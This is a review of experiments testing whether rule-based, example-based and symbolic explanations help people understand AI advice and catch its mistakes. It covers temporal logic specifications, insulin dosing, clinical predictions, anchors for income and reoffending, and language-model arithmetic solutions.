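In the worked example, a service robot should follow every pickup with a delivery before making another pickup. The program starts from two labelled runs and prompts the teacher for anything required that is missing. The teacher answers that the robot should deliver the object after picking it up, and the program first searches formulas that fit this hint. At one point, its best candidate formula requires only that a delivery follow each pickup, so it shows the teacher a run with two pickups and then one delivery.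 The teacher rejects the run, which rules out that formula. The program finds the right formula after 16 labels, or 20 without the hint.

Roy and Huang used a simulated teacher in this example and throughout their tests, which covered 36 target formulas. The program identified every target when it compared all the remaining candidates, but the tests didn't measure how well people would label the runs. Each label permanently removes every formula that conflicts with it, so one mistake could discard the correct formula. If a person mislabelled one run in 50, about 28 per cent of 16-label sessions would contain at least one mistake. Roy and Huang describe temporal logic as interpretable, but their method doesn't require people to interpret it.

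Experts also turn to runs when formulas get long. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) translated sections of driving codes, averaging 273 words, into temporal logic. The researchers found it slow and difficult to compare the formulas with the text, so they generated runs that broke each formula and judged whether those runs also broke the driving code. A run that breaks the formula but not the code shows that the formula is too strict. This method can't catch formulas that are too lenient, because the dangerous runs they allow don't break them. In the flag example, it would never generate the nine losing plans.

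### Training people to check

The remaining option is practice, and *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tutor that provides it. Each wrong answer in the tutor corresponds to a known misconception. A learner who picks one sees an example run that shows why it is wrong, and a learner who keeps making the same error gets an explanation of the misconception. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23 per cent wrong, most often by assuming an "always" that wasn't there. These figures don't measure whether the tutor makes anyone better at approving a robot's specification.

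The results of formal-methods experts in the capture-the-flag experiment suggest that knowing the notation may not be enough to check specifications. Courses in formal methods include little practice at checking them by hand. Hurley and colleagues wonder whether lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who look for loopholes for a living, would do better than experts in logic, but they have not tested this.

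## Rules attached to insulin advice and clinical predictions

A rule that explains one piece of medical advice can be a single sentence, whereas a temporal logic formula has to cover every plan a robot might follow. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) tested such rules with people choosing insulin doses. The rules helped people name the factor behind the advice, but did not help them predict the advice in new situations or choose significantly more correct doses. People who saw the rules also followed the advice more often.

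### An adviser with three wrong thresholds

People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin to control their blood sugar, and the right dose for a meal depends on circumstances such as exercise and alcohol. The study's simulated adviser received three facts about a situation and recommended a higher or lower dose than usual. It followed fixed rules and had no neural network. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand.

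The explanations were contrastive, meaning that they compared the advice with the alternative. In the paper's example of a rule, the adviser recommends a lower dose because the temperature is below 10 degrees, and would have recommended a normal dose if it were above 30 degrees. An example-based explanation of similar advice instead describes two past days, one at 7 degrees when a lower dose was correct and one at 31 degrees when a normal dose was correct. The rule shows where the advice changes, which people have to work out for themselves from the examples.

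The study had two experiments, each with 45 Dutch volunteers who imagined that they had diabetes. In both, one group saw rules, one saw examples and one saw no explanations. The first experiment measured understanding, and the insulin advice was always right. After 18 practice situations, participants predicted the advice in 30 new ones and named the deciding factor.

The second experiment measured persuasion and task performance, and a third of the advice was wrong. The researchers created the errors by changing three of the adviser's thresholds:

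| Factor | Effect on dose | Correct threshold | Adviser's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned exercise | Lower | Over 17 minutes | Over 20 minutes |
| Temperature | Higher | Above 26°C | Above 31°C |
| Expected tension | Higher | Above 3 (a little tense) | Above 4 (quite tense) |

The adviser's rules for alcohol, illness and sleep were correct. Participants practised on 18 situations, learning after each whether their dose was right, and then chose doses in 30 more with the adviser's help.

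### What people understood and what they followed

In the first experiment, people without explanations named the deciding factor nearly 70 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing. Those who had seen rules did better than both other groups (p < .001). The groups did not differ significantly in predicting the advice (p = .264), but with only 15 people in each, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The paper also reports the same F statistic for both results, although it fits only the first result, so the size of any difference in prediction is unclear.

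Naming the factor is easier than predicting new advice, because each rule shown during practice named one. To predict new advice, a person also needs the threshold and may need to know which of several factors takes priority. Participants said the explanations were hard to apply to new situations. The robot's symbolic panel and the Minecraft teammate's tree did improve prediction, perhaps because they showed a sequence of actions or a whole policy instead of one threshold at a time.

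People who had seen rules also had a stronger feeling of understanding the adviser than people without explanations did (p = .001). But across all participants, this feeling was not correlated with how well they predicted the advice (r = −.01).

In the second experiment, people followed the advice more often with rules (p = .049) or examples (p < .001) than with no explanation. The result for rules is fragile because it barely passes the usual significance threshold and comes from an analysis that left out one person in the rules group who had followed only a third of the advice. The number of correct doses was slightly higher with explanations, but the difference between the groups was not significant (p = .192).

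The researchers had expected the opposite, that rules would improve decisions but do little to persuade people. They conclude that explanations made people follow advice more often even when it was wrong. Their measure doesn't establish this, because it combines the times people followed right advice with the times they followed wrong advice.

The number of correct doses makes it possible to separate the two, because anyone who rejected wrong advice automatically chose the correct dose. With 10 wrong recommendations out of 30:

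wrong advice followed = (all advice followed − correct doses + 10) / 2

Overreliance therefore rose only if explanations increased the number of recommendations people followed by more than the number of doses they got right. If people followed three more recommendations and also got three more doses right, they accepted no more wrong advice. One increase was significant and the other was not, but this doesn't show whether overreliance rose, because van der Waa and colleagues did not test the difference between the two increases.

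### Why understanding a rule doesn't show whether it is right

Suppose the temperature is 28 degrees and temperature decides the dose. The correct dose is higher than usual, because the true threshold is 26. The adviser recommends a lower dose and explains that it would have recommended a higher one above 31 degrees. A participant can confirm that it is 28 degrees and that 28 is below 31, so the advice follows from the rule. The mistake is the threshold of 31, and the explanation gives no evidence for it.

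The hospital cart's 2-metre rule had the same problem. In the insulin experiment, people could in principle have learned the true thresholds from feedback during practice, but they saw only six errors, an average of two for each wrong threshold. That is little evidence for telling a threshold of 17 minutes of exercise from one of 20.

Someone with relevant experience might do better. A person with diabetes who remembers needing extra insulin on a 28-degree day could object to the rule, but would have less to dispute if told only to take less insulin. This is probably the best argument for showing rules to patients and clinicians. The researchers could not test it because they chose people without diabetes to avoid differences in knowledge and misconceptions.

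The researchers think the explanations fell short because they didn't give the reasons behind the rules, which several participants had asked for. A reason would help only if people could check it too. A plausible but mistaken account of how heat affects insulin could make the wrong threshold more convincing.

### Healthcare workers and a neural network

Unlike the insulin study, *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) used a real neural network and participants who worked in healthcare. The analysis covered 28 people, including 20 nurses and five doctors. Each participant read the medical histories of two patients and estimated each patient's chance of having a heart attack soon, from 0 to 100 per cent. Participants then saw a yes-or-no prediction from the network, Doctor AI, and could revise their estimate.

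For one of the two patients, participants also saw an explanation from Doctor XAI, a program that draws on medical knowledge about diagnoses. It marked in blue the past diagnoses that had influenced the prediction, and added in yellow diagnoses that the patient did not have but that would have changed the prediction. A written summary appeared below. Participants saw named concepts rather than an if-then rule, but the yellow diagnoses, like the insulin rules, showed what would have led to a different result.

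The main measure was the weight of advice, which compares how far a person moved with how far they could have moved:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |AI's prediction − first estimate|

The AI always predicted a heart attack, so its prediction counted as 100. Someone who moved their estimate from 40 to 60 would have covered 20 of the 60 points between their first estimate and the AI's prediction, a weight of 0.33. The median weight was 0.31 with an explanation and 0 without one (p = .002), so at least half of the participants did not change their estimate when they saw only the prediction. The formula ignores direction, so anyone who moved away from the AI's prediction would also have scored above zero.

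The explanation made no significant difference, however, to people's stated trust (p = .881), to the change in their confidence after seeing the advice (p = .869) or to their intention to use the system (p = .076). In written comments, 54 per cent asked for an explanation when they had seen only the prediction, but most were dissatisfied with the one they got. One doctor had expected it to make the decision easier, but found it took a long time to interpret. An explanation can therefore influence people who don't like it and don't report trusting the system more.

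The study didn't test wrong advice. The researchers chose only patients whose heart attacks the network had predicted correctly, so anyone who moved towards 100 became more accurate. Participants may have corrected a tendency to rely too little on the network, or they may have been just as ready to follow a mistake. Panigutti and colleagues acknowledge that overreliance is possible and leave tests with wrong advice to future work. *Co-design of human-centered, explainable AI for clinical decision support*, a later paper by Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, treats presenting an explanation to users as a separate problem from extracting it from the network.

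### Whether examples are safer than rules

In the insulin experiment, examples increased how often people followed the advice at least as clearly as rules did, and the difference between the two was not significant (p = .068). This result doesn't support the idea that examples are safer than rules because people can compare past cases with the current one.

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, measured reliance on right and wrong advice separately. They asked 274 people to identify the birds in 12 photographs, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion, which was right for seven of them. One group saw only the suggestion. The others also saw a heatmap of the features that had influenced the AI, the two most similar photographs from its training data, or both. None of these explanations is symbolic, so the experiment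 provides evidence about examples but not about rules.

| Average result | No explanation | Heatmap | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began wrong, then switched to right advice | 41% | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Began right and resisted wrong advice | 89% | 84% | 79% | 73% |
| Final accuracy | 66.9% | 65.5% | 65.4% | 63.4% |

The two groups that saw examples switched to right advice significantly more often than the heatmap group. They also resisted wrong advice significantly less often than people without explanations. These comparisons were exploratory, but they suggest that examples made the AI more persuasive whether it was right or wrong, without improving final accuracy.

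In a second task, people guessed the AI's answer from the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong, good examples led to correct guesses 34 percentage points more often than good heatmaps did. So examples helped people work out which bird species the AI had chosen, but didn't help them reject that answer. If a network mistakes one species for another, similar photographs of the wrong species can both reveal its answer and make it look plausible.

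Clinical evidence doesn't show that examples are safer either. Casolin and colleagues cite a clinical study that found no significant difference between example-based and feature-based explanations in how often people accepted recommendations. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations of the features in a particular image than with typical examples.

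The choice of examples may matter more than the format. Both examples in the insulin explanations showed doses that had proved correct. Showing a similar past case where the adviser was wrong would have given people a reason to doubt its advice, but neither experiment tested this.

### Clinicians and deliberately wrong advice

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) had ten hospital doctors each judge ten real COVID-19 cases, for which AI models predicted whether the patient needed to be admitted. They deliberately included some wrong advice. One explanation was a small decision tree that can be rewritten as if-then rules. It approximated a model that combines many decision trees, not a neural network, and agreed with that model on 48 of the 50 cases. The doctors also saw a chart of how much each factor had contributed, and a diagram from a separate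 probabilistic model.

Each doctor saw five correct predictions followed by five wrong ones, and knew that some would be wrong. On average, they agreed with 86 per cent of the predictions. Even if they accepted every correct one, they accepted an average of at least 3.6 of the five wrong ones, or 72 per cent. Agreement tended to be higher among more experienced doctors. Two doctors thought aloud, and both spent longer on the tree than on either of the other explanations, averaging over 30 seconds a case, but each still agreed with nine of the ten predictions.

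These figures don't show that the tree caused the overreliance, because everyone saw all three explanations before answering. Putting the correct predictions first may also have built trust. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable decisions about borderline patients.

Wrong suggestions can mislead specialists in other settings too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent. Bergomi and colleagues' study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the explanations added to an effect like this.

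A larger experiment did include such a group. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 257 medical students to choose drugs for patients in 15 written cases. The language model GPT-4o recommended a drug and was right about 73 per cent of the time. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, explanations raised accuracy by about 3.3 points on average.

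The explanations were written in prose, but they cited test results and thresholds, much like rules. In the paper's sample case, a man who has had a heart attack has high cholesterol and very high triglycerides, another type of fat in the blood. The AI gives a 70 per cent chance that the right drug is atorvastatin, which mainly lowers cholesterol, and a 30 per cent chance that it is fenofibrate, which mainly lowers triglycerides. The AI correctly explains that both results are above their recommended limits. But the results point to different drugs, so the choice depends on which problem to treat first. A student can check the numbers against the patient's record, but needs medical knowledge to decide which problem takes priority.

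When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered the students' accuracy by 6.6 points if the advice included percentages and by 3.1 if it named only one drug. Khanna and colleagues argue that explanations mislead because the model writes equally persuasive ones for right and wrong answers. Participants in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) made a related objection, that the system displayed the same types of argument for every case, however ambiguous. They wanted information about the quality of both the prediction and the explanation.

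Other experiments on written explanations also provide little evidence that they help people catch errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent (p = .007) but did not significantly change how often people overrode wrong advice (40.0 per cent without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, p = .515). The overall measure of appropriate reliance improved, even though the explanations did not help people tell right advice from wrong.

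However, the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a study of clinicians in which explanations improved a combined score for accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Because the score combines the two, the improvement doesn't by itself show that they got better at detecting errors.

Expertise sometimes helps people resist wrong advice. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes an experiment on diagnosing skin diseases. Non-experts trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, but incorrect advice did not mislead clinicians. The clinicians did best when they saw only the prediction, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. But among Khanna and colleagues' medical students, explanations of wrong advice did the most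 harm to those who were competent and suitably unsure of themselves, who lost 12.4 percentage points.

An explanation can also give reasons against the AI's answer. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had doctors diagnose patients from lists of symptoms with help from a simulated AI and rate their trust in it after each case. The doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 per cent when it was higher.

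The researchers then had the AI give reasons for its answer when trust was low and reasons it might be wrong when trust was high. Across this task and a science quiz for the general public, the approach reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38 per cent. The approach requires knowing how much a person trusts the AI at each moment. Srinivasan and Thomason could not infer this accurately from people's behaviour, so participants had to keep reporting it.

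## If-then rules beside income and reoffending predictions

The researchers in the insulin study wrote their rules by hand, but software can generate a rule for each prediction a neural network makes. One well-known method produces rules called anchors, which can help people predict what a model will do. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) added anchors to an AI's predictions of income and reoffending. People's decisions did not clearly improve, and people became no better at noticing the AI's mistakes.

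### How an anchor describes a prediction

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) defines an anchor as an if-then rule that fits the case being explained and almost always keeps the model's output the same when it holds. One anchor for a model that predicts people's income is *if someone has no capital gain or loss and has never married, predict $50,000 a year or less*. If that person's age, job and working hours were all different, the model would still nearly always give the same answer.

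Two numbers describe an anchor A for a case x:

precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that A holds for z)

coverage(A) = P(A holds for z)

Here f is the model and z is a randomly drawn case. Precision is the share of cases meeting the rule's conditions for which the model gives the same output as it does for x. It resembles fidelity, but counts only those cases. Coverage is the share of all cases that meet the rule's conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 95 per cent and, among the rules that reach it, prefer the one with the greatest coverage.

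Checking every possible rule would take too long, so the software builds rules up gradually:

1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to everyone.
2. Make candidate rules by adding one condition that is true of the person.
3. Draw random cases that meet each candidate's conditions, run the model on them and count how often the output matches. Draw more cases for the leading candidates until it is clear which are best.
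4. Keep the ten best candidates, add another condition to each and test again.
5. Accept a rule once the samples show with high confidence that its precision is at least 95 per cent, and return the accepted rule with the greatest coverage.

Suppose a model predicts a low income for a woman who has never married, has no capital gain or loss and works 40 hours a week. The software tries rules on 1,000 people, with these invented results:

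| Rule | People covered | Of these, predicted a low income | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capital gain or loss | 850 | 490 | 58% | 85% |
| Works under 45 hours | 700 | 420 | 60% | 70% |
| Never married | 300 | 264 | 88% | 30% |
| Never married, works under 45 hours | 220 | 202 | 92% | 22% |
| Never married, no capital gain or loss | 270 | 259 | 96% | 27% |

Ignoring sampling error, only the last rule qualifies. Adding a condition raised its precision but reduced its coverage.

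In practice, anchors often cover very few cases. When Ribeiro and colleagues applied anchors for neural networks to new cases, the average anchor covered 7.6 per cent of people in the income data and 1.1 per cent in data on people released from prison. Anchors also get long when a case is close to the model's decision boundary. One model gave a man a 57 per cent chance of a high income, and the anchor for that prediction needed nine conditions, including his race, age band and type of job.

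Two anchors can also give opposite predictions for the same person. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this unlikely, but *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated their setup and found such conflicts in all 12 combinations of dataset and model. For neural networks, 0.5 to 3.6 per cent of pairs of anchors with different predictions could apply to the same case.

### Why a precise rule can explain a wrong prediction

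The formula for precision includes the model's output but not the true answer. If 70 of the 259 people in the last row of the table had high incomes, the model would be wrong about 27 per cent of the group, but the anchor's precision would still be 96 per cent. If a network wrongly predicted a low income for everyone who had never married, the anchor would be shorter and have a precision of 100 per cent.

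An anchor can still expose a fault when the rule is unreasonable. One of the anchors for reoffending predicts rearrest for unmarried black men with one to five previous offences whose crime was not against property. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the model, which combined many decision trees, would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions. For a picture of a dog, a system that answers questions about photographs had the one-word anchor "What". It answered "dog" even when asked what floor the picture showed.

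These anchors give people reasons to doubt a model in general. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested six ways of explaining a biased loan model, one of which used anchors, and found that people trusted the model less when they understood the explanations better. Lower trust is desirable when a model is biased, but someone deciding about a particular defendant needs to know whether the prediction for that defendant is right, and an anchor doesn't show this.

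### Predicting what the model will do

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students with some training in machine learning. The students looked at ten of a model's predictions, then predicted its output for ten new people. They did this again after seeing one explanation and after seeing two. The researchers told them to choose "I don't know" unless they were very confident.

The study compared the if-then rules with LIME, an earlier method by the same researchers that lists a few features with a weight for how much each one raises or lowers the output.

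| | Income: answered | Income: right when answered | Reoffending: answered | Reoffending: right when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 55% | 64% | 83% |
| One LIME explanation | 89% | 68% | 55% | 98% |
| One anchor | 43% | 100% | 25% | 98% |
| Two LIME explanations | 79% | 90% | 63% | 73% |
| Two anchors | 62% | 87% | 45% | 96% |

Students who saw anchors were usually right when they answered, and they answered faster than with LIME explanations. They took 13 seconds per income prediction after seeing one anchor, compared with 28.5 seconds after one LIME explanation. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors.

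But the students with anchors also declined to answer much more often. Multiplying the percentage of cases they answered by the percentage of those answers that were correct gives roughly the share of all cases they predicted correctly. After two explanations, this was 54 per cent with anchors and 71 per cent with LIME for income, and 43 and 46 per cent for reoffending. Anchors seem to have helped people recognise when they didn't know what the model would do, which is useful, but people did not predict more of its behaviour correctly.

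Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, removed the "I don't know" option, compared each person's predictions before and after seeing explanations of the same examples, and chose cases so that the model was wrong half the time. If the model had usually been right, people could have predicted its output by working out the true answer.

In 39 tests, undergraduates predicted the output of neural networks that classified people's income or labelled film reviews as positive or negative. Each test used one of five kinds of explanation. Some questions were about new cases, and others were about altered versions of a case the person had just seen.

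On income, people were right about 71 per cent of the time without explanations. Anchors raised this by 5.0 points, which was not significant (p = .234), and LIME raised it by 11.3 points (p = .014). These results don't establish that LIME is better than anchors, because the margins of error were almost nine points either way and the two ranges overlap. On film reviews, neither method made a significant difference.

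One of the film reviews shows a weakness of anchors. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The researchers then changed that word to "teary", altered two others, and asked people whether the network's classification would change. It did, but people could not have predicted this from the anchor, because an anchor only gives conditions that are enough for an output. When those conditions no longer hold, the output could be anything.

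Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted the model's output better after explanations they had rated highly.

### Making the decision instead

Alufaisan and colleagues recruited 300 participants online. After ten practice cases, each participant read descriptions of 50 people. Half of the participants judged whether each person had a high or low income, using US census data. The other half judged whether each defendant would reoffend within two years, using records from COMPAS, a risk-scoring system in the US courts. The right answers were evenly split, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

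For each task, the researchers formed three groups of 50 people. One group had no AI, one saw the AI's prediction, and one saw the prediction with an anchor. After each case, everyone learned whether their decision was right. The income AI was a neural network and was right for about 84 per cent of the cases people saw. The reoffending AI was a support vector machine, not a neural network, and was right for about 69 per cent.

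| Comparison of accuracy | Income | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone against no AI | Better (p < .01) | No significant difference |
| Prediction and anchor against no AI | Better (p < .001) | No significant difference |
| Prediction and anchor against prediction alone | No significant difference (p = .28) | No significant difference |

People predicting reoffending without AI were right 63.7 per cent of the time, and the average across all six groups was 65.7 per cent. The paper shows the other groups' averages only in a chart.

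In the income task, people with anchors did clearly better than people with no AI, but most of that gain came from the prediction. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without a group that saw only the prediction, these results would have looked like a success for explanations.

People followed the AI less often when it was wrong than when it was right (p < .001), and they distinguished right predictions from wrong ones better on income than on reoffending. Anchors, the if-then rules, did not significantly change how often people followed the AI (p = .62) or how well they made this distinction, so there was no clear sign that rules affected overreliance. In the insulin experiment, by contrast, people followed advice more often when it came with a rule.

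Only 14 of the 200 people who saw predictions scored higher than the AI on the same cases, so there was almost no sign of complementary performance. Ten of the 14 had seen reoffending predictions alone and three had seen them with anchors, although the researchers had expected anchors to help people outdo the AI.

### How firm the finding of no benefit is

The income result is consistent with a modest benefit. With groups of this size and scores this spread out, a p-value of .28 corresponds to a gap of about three or four points, in this case favouring anchors. An ordinary test would miss a true gain of five or six points about one time in five. The experiment is good evidence against a large benefit. Alufaisan and colleagues call the evidence for explanations inconclusive, which is fair.

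The reoffending result is harder to interpret because even the prediction didn't help people, although someone who accepted every prediction would have scored about 69 per cent, five points more than people managed without AI. An explanation of the prediction therefore had little chance to help.

Many participants may also have paid little attention to the anchors. Seeing one did not meaningfully increase the time they took to decide. Asked about their strategy, 80 people described using the facts about the person without mentioning the AI, 39 described combining those facts with the AI's prediction, and 16 said they mainly followed the AI. The median session lasted 18 minutes, or about 18 seconds per case.

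More careful reading might not have helped much, since an anchor doesn't make a prediction of income or reoffending easier to check. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), which reanalysed two earlier experiments, found that most of an explanation's potential value lay in helping people use information already in the case. An anchor does this only if the features behind the model's prediction are also the ones people should base their decision on.

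Anchors did not make people more confident than predictions alone did. But rules can make people more confident than another kind of explanation does. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), a study of predictions about business processes, people who perceived the AI as accurate reported an average confidence of 4.07 after rules and 3.61 after a list of important features.

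### Rules about where a model fails

A rule can instead describe when to rely on the AI, such as *if the picture shows an empty motorway at night, use the AI's answer*. Unlike an anchor, such a rule is based on how often the AI has been right.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed a method that learns these rules from records of people working with and without an AI. It looks for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little, and scores each group by

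gain = errors with people's current habits − errors if they followed the rule

If people make 30 errors on 100 pictures of motorways at night and the AI makes 12, the rule "use the AI" has a gain of 18. A language model describes the group in words. The software then looks for pictures that the description wrongly includes or leaves out, which the language model can use to improve it. One description changed from motorways at night in any weather to clear, uncongested motorways at night.

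People then learn the rules in short lessons before they start work. In each lesson, they judge an example, find out whether they and the AI were right, and read the rule and how accurate people and the AI are on similar cases. The researchers tested the lessons on two tasks, looking for traffic lights in blurred photographs with help from a neural network and answering multiple-choice exam questions with help from the language model GPT-3.5. Some people, with or without the lessons, saw the relevant rule as a recommendation while they worked.

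| Average accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI and recommendations, after lessons | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons improved accuracy on traffic lights compared with using the AI without lessons (p = .042 after correction for multiple tests). The trained group's average accuracy was also higher than that of either people or the AI alone. The group decided faster, taking 5.9 seconds per picture instead of 7.8.

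It is less clear that the written rules caused the improvement. Lessons with examples and feedback but no rules led to 80.4 per cent accuracy. That was not a significant gain over the AI without lessons, but the two kinds of lesson differed by only 2.2 points, and the researchers don't report a direct test between them. The lessons without rules also drew their examples from groups found by a different method, so the rules were not the only difference.

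On exam questions, the lessons made no difference, and recommendations without lessons appeared to lower accuracy, though not significantly after correction (p = .101). Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the lessons added little because the AI was so much better than people at these questions and its explanations often indicated uncertainty. Everyone in both experiments had also read a summary of the AI's accuracy, including the types of cases where it did better or worse.

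An explanation can also describe an AI's bias. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) asked non-experts to grant or deny parole, first with an AI's recommendation and then with an explanation of this kind. The paper reports that the explanations made people's decisions fairer.

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, returned to income prediction with a decision tree that predicted the AI's mistakes. The AI was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, not a neural network. The researchers trained the separate tree on whether the AI had been right or wrong about each person. It could tell the AI's correct predictions from its mistakes only 66 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50. The tree had 517 nodes, and the researchers worried that showing it would overwhelm people, so participants saw only one figure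 from it, the AI's accuracy for similar individuals, next to the AI's overall accuracy of 80 per cent.

The 272 participants each judged 40 people. Those without AI scored 78.0 per cent, and those with only its predictions scored 79.0 per cent. Those also shown the figure from the tree scored 81.5 per cent, and those shown the AI's ordinary confidence score instead scored 82.5 per cent. Both of these scores were significantly higher than the score without AI, but the paper doesn't test them against the score with predictions alone.

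The AI was wrong about eight of the 40 people. The researchers chose these cases so that the extra figure was appropriately low in four and misleadingly high in the other four. Compared with people who saw only predictions, those who also saw the tree's figure had 45 per cent lower odds of accepting a wrong prediction when the figure was low, but 88 per cent higher odds when it was high. Across all eight mistakes, the tree's figure did not significantly change overreliance. The confidence score had the same mixed effect, and the two displays did not differ significantly on either kind of mistake.

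People therefore used the figure, and it helped them only when it was right. A tree that better predicted the AI's mistakes could reduce overreliance, but we can't tell from this experiment whether reading the tree's rules would help people, because nobody saw them.

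## Language-model reasoning shown as programs and graphs

A rule shown beside an income prediction gives people little to check the prediction against, but with a worked solution to an arithmetic problem, they can compare each step with the question and redo the sums. If explanations help when they are easy to check, arithmetic is a good place to look for a benefit. In two experiments, people looked for mistakes in language-model solutions displayed in different ways. People did worst with plain step-by-step prose in one experiment, but in the other it was among the best formats.

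### One mistake in three forms

A bakery bakes 12 trays of 8 rolls. It sells 30 rolls in the morning and half of the rest in the afternoon. How many are left? The answer is 33, but this invented solution contains a planted error:

> The bakery bakes 12 × 8 = 96 rolls. It sells 30 in the morning, so 96 − 30 = 66 remain. In the afternoon it sells half, which is 96 ÷ 2 = 48. That leaves 66 − 48 = 18 rolls.

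The same solution as a program, with the value of each variable beside it:

```
baked = 12 * 8                           # 96
after_morning = baked - 30               # 66
afternoon_sales = baked / 2              # 48
left = after_morning - afternoon_sales   # 18
```

And as a graph:

```
                        +-- minus 30 --> after morning: 66 ---+
12 x 8 --> baked: 96 ---+                                     +--> left: 18
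                        +-- half ------> afternoon sales: 48 -+
```

The arithmetic is correct, but the third step halves the 96 rolls baked instead of the 66 left after the morning. In the prose, "half" repeats the question's wording, and the reader has to remember what 96 stood for. The program names the quantity, so a reader can compare `baked` with "half of the rest". In the graph, a reader can see without looking at the numbers that the arrow to the afternoon sales starts in the wrong place.

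The reader still has to compare each form with the question, and someone who misread the question the same way the model did would approve all three. Missing steps are harder to spot because there is no wrong name or arrow to notice.

### Ten solutions, nine of them wrong

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned undergraduates to one of four displays: plain prose, interactive prose, an interactive program or an interactive graph. They analyzed data from 125 students, after excluding four who were unusually fast or slow.

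Each student judged ten solutions to school arithmetic problems, with no time limit. One solution was correct, and the other nine each contained a different kind of planted error, such as a miscalculation, a wrong unit or a missing step. When students judged a solution incorrect, they also had to say which step was wrong.

| | Plain prose | Interactive prose | Interactive program | Interactive graph |
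|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions judged correctly | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Faulty step identified | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Average time per solution | 64.7 s | 59.5 s | 60.1 s | 57.9 s |

After correction for multiple tests, students judged more solutions correctly with interactive prose (p = .047), the program (p = .023) and the graph (p = .003) than with plain prose. They also identified the faulty step better with each of the three (p = .045, p = .021 and p < .001). The time students took did not differ significantly between any two displays.

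The paper calls the figures in the top row error detection rates, but they also count answers on the one correct solution. Someone who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90 per cent, more than any group averaged. A display that only made people more suspicious would therefore have raised the score. The paper shows accuracy on correct solutions only in a chart.

The averages still set limits on how many errors people caught. The plain-prose group caught between 71 per cent of the errors, if everyone accepted the correct solution, and 82 per cent, if everyone rejected it. The range for the graph group is 84 to 95 per cent, so it caught more errors than the plain-prose group whatever the false-alarm rates. The range for the program group is 81 to 92 per cent, which slightly overlaps with that for plain prose. The results for identifying the faulty step are more convincing, because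 people can't locate an error just by being suspicious.

The paper reports the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12, for accuracy, finding the faulty step, and time. Identical results for all three are very unlikely, so at least two are probably mistakes. The pairwise tests have their own figures.

### How much the symbols added

The three interactive displays all kept the question beside the solution, listed the key quantities in a summary, gave each quantity its own colour throughout, and had buttons for moving through the steps. Because interactive prose had these aids without turning the text into code or a diagram, it helps separate the effect of the aids from that of symbolic form.

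The interactive aids seem to account for more of the gain than the program or graph format. People were 7.1 points more accurate with interactive prose than with plain prose. Compared with interactive prose, accuracy was 1.9 points higher with the program and 5.0 points higher with the graph, but the differences among the three interactive displays were not statistically significant. With about 31 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for the graph.

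The 7.1 points are not purely a gain from interactivity, because a summary and colours would work just as well on paper. Labelling quantities and tracking them by colour also gives prose some of the advantages of a program's variables. Testing plain versions of the program and graph, without the shared aids, would have shown what symbolic form does alone, but Zhou and colleagues did not do this.

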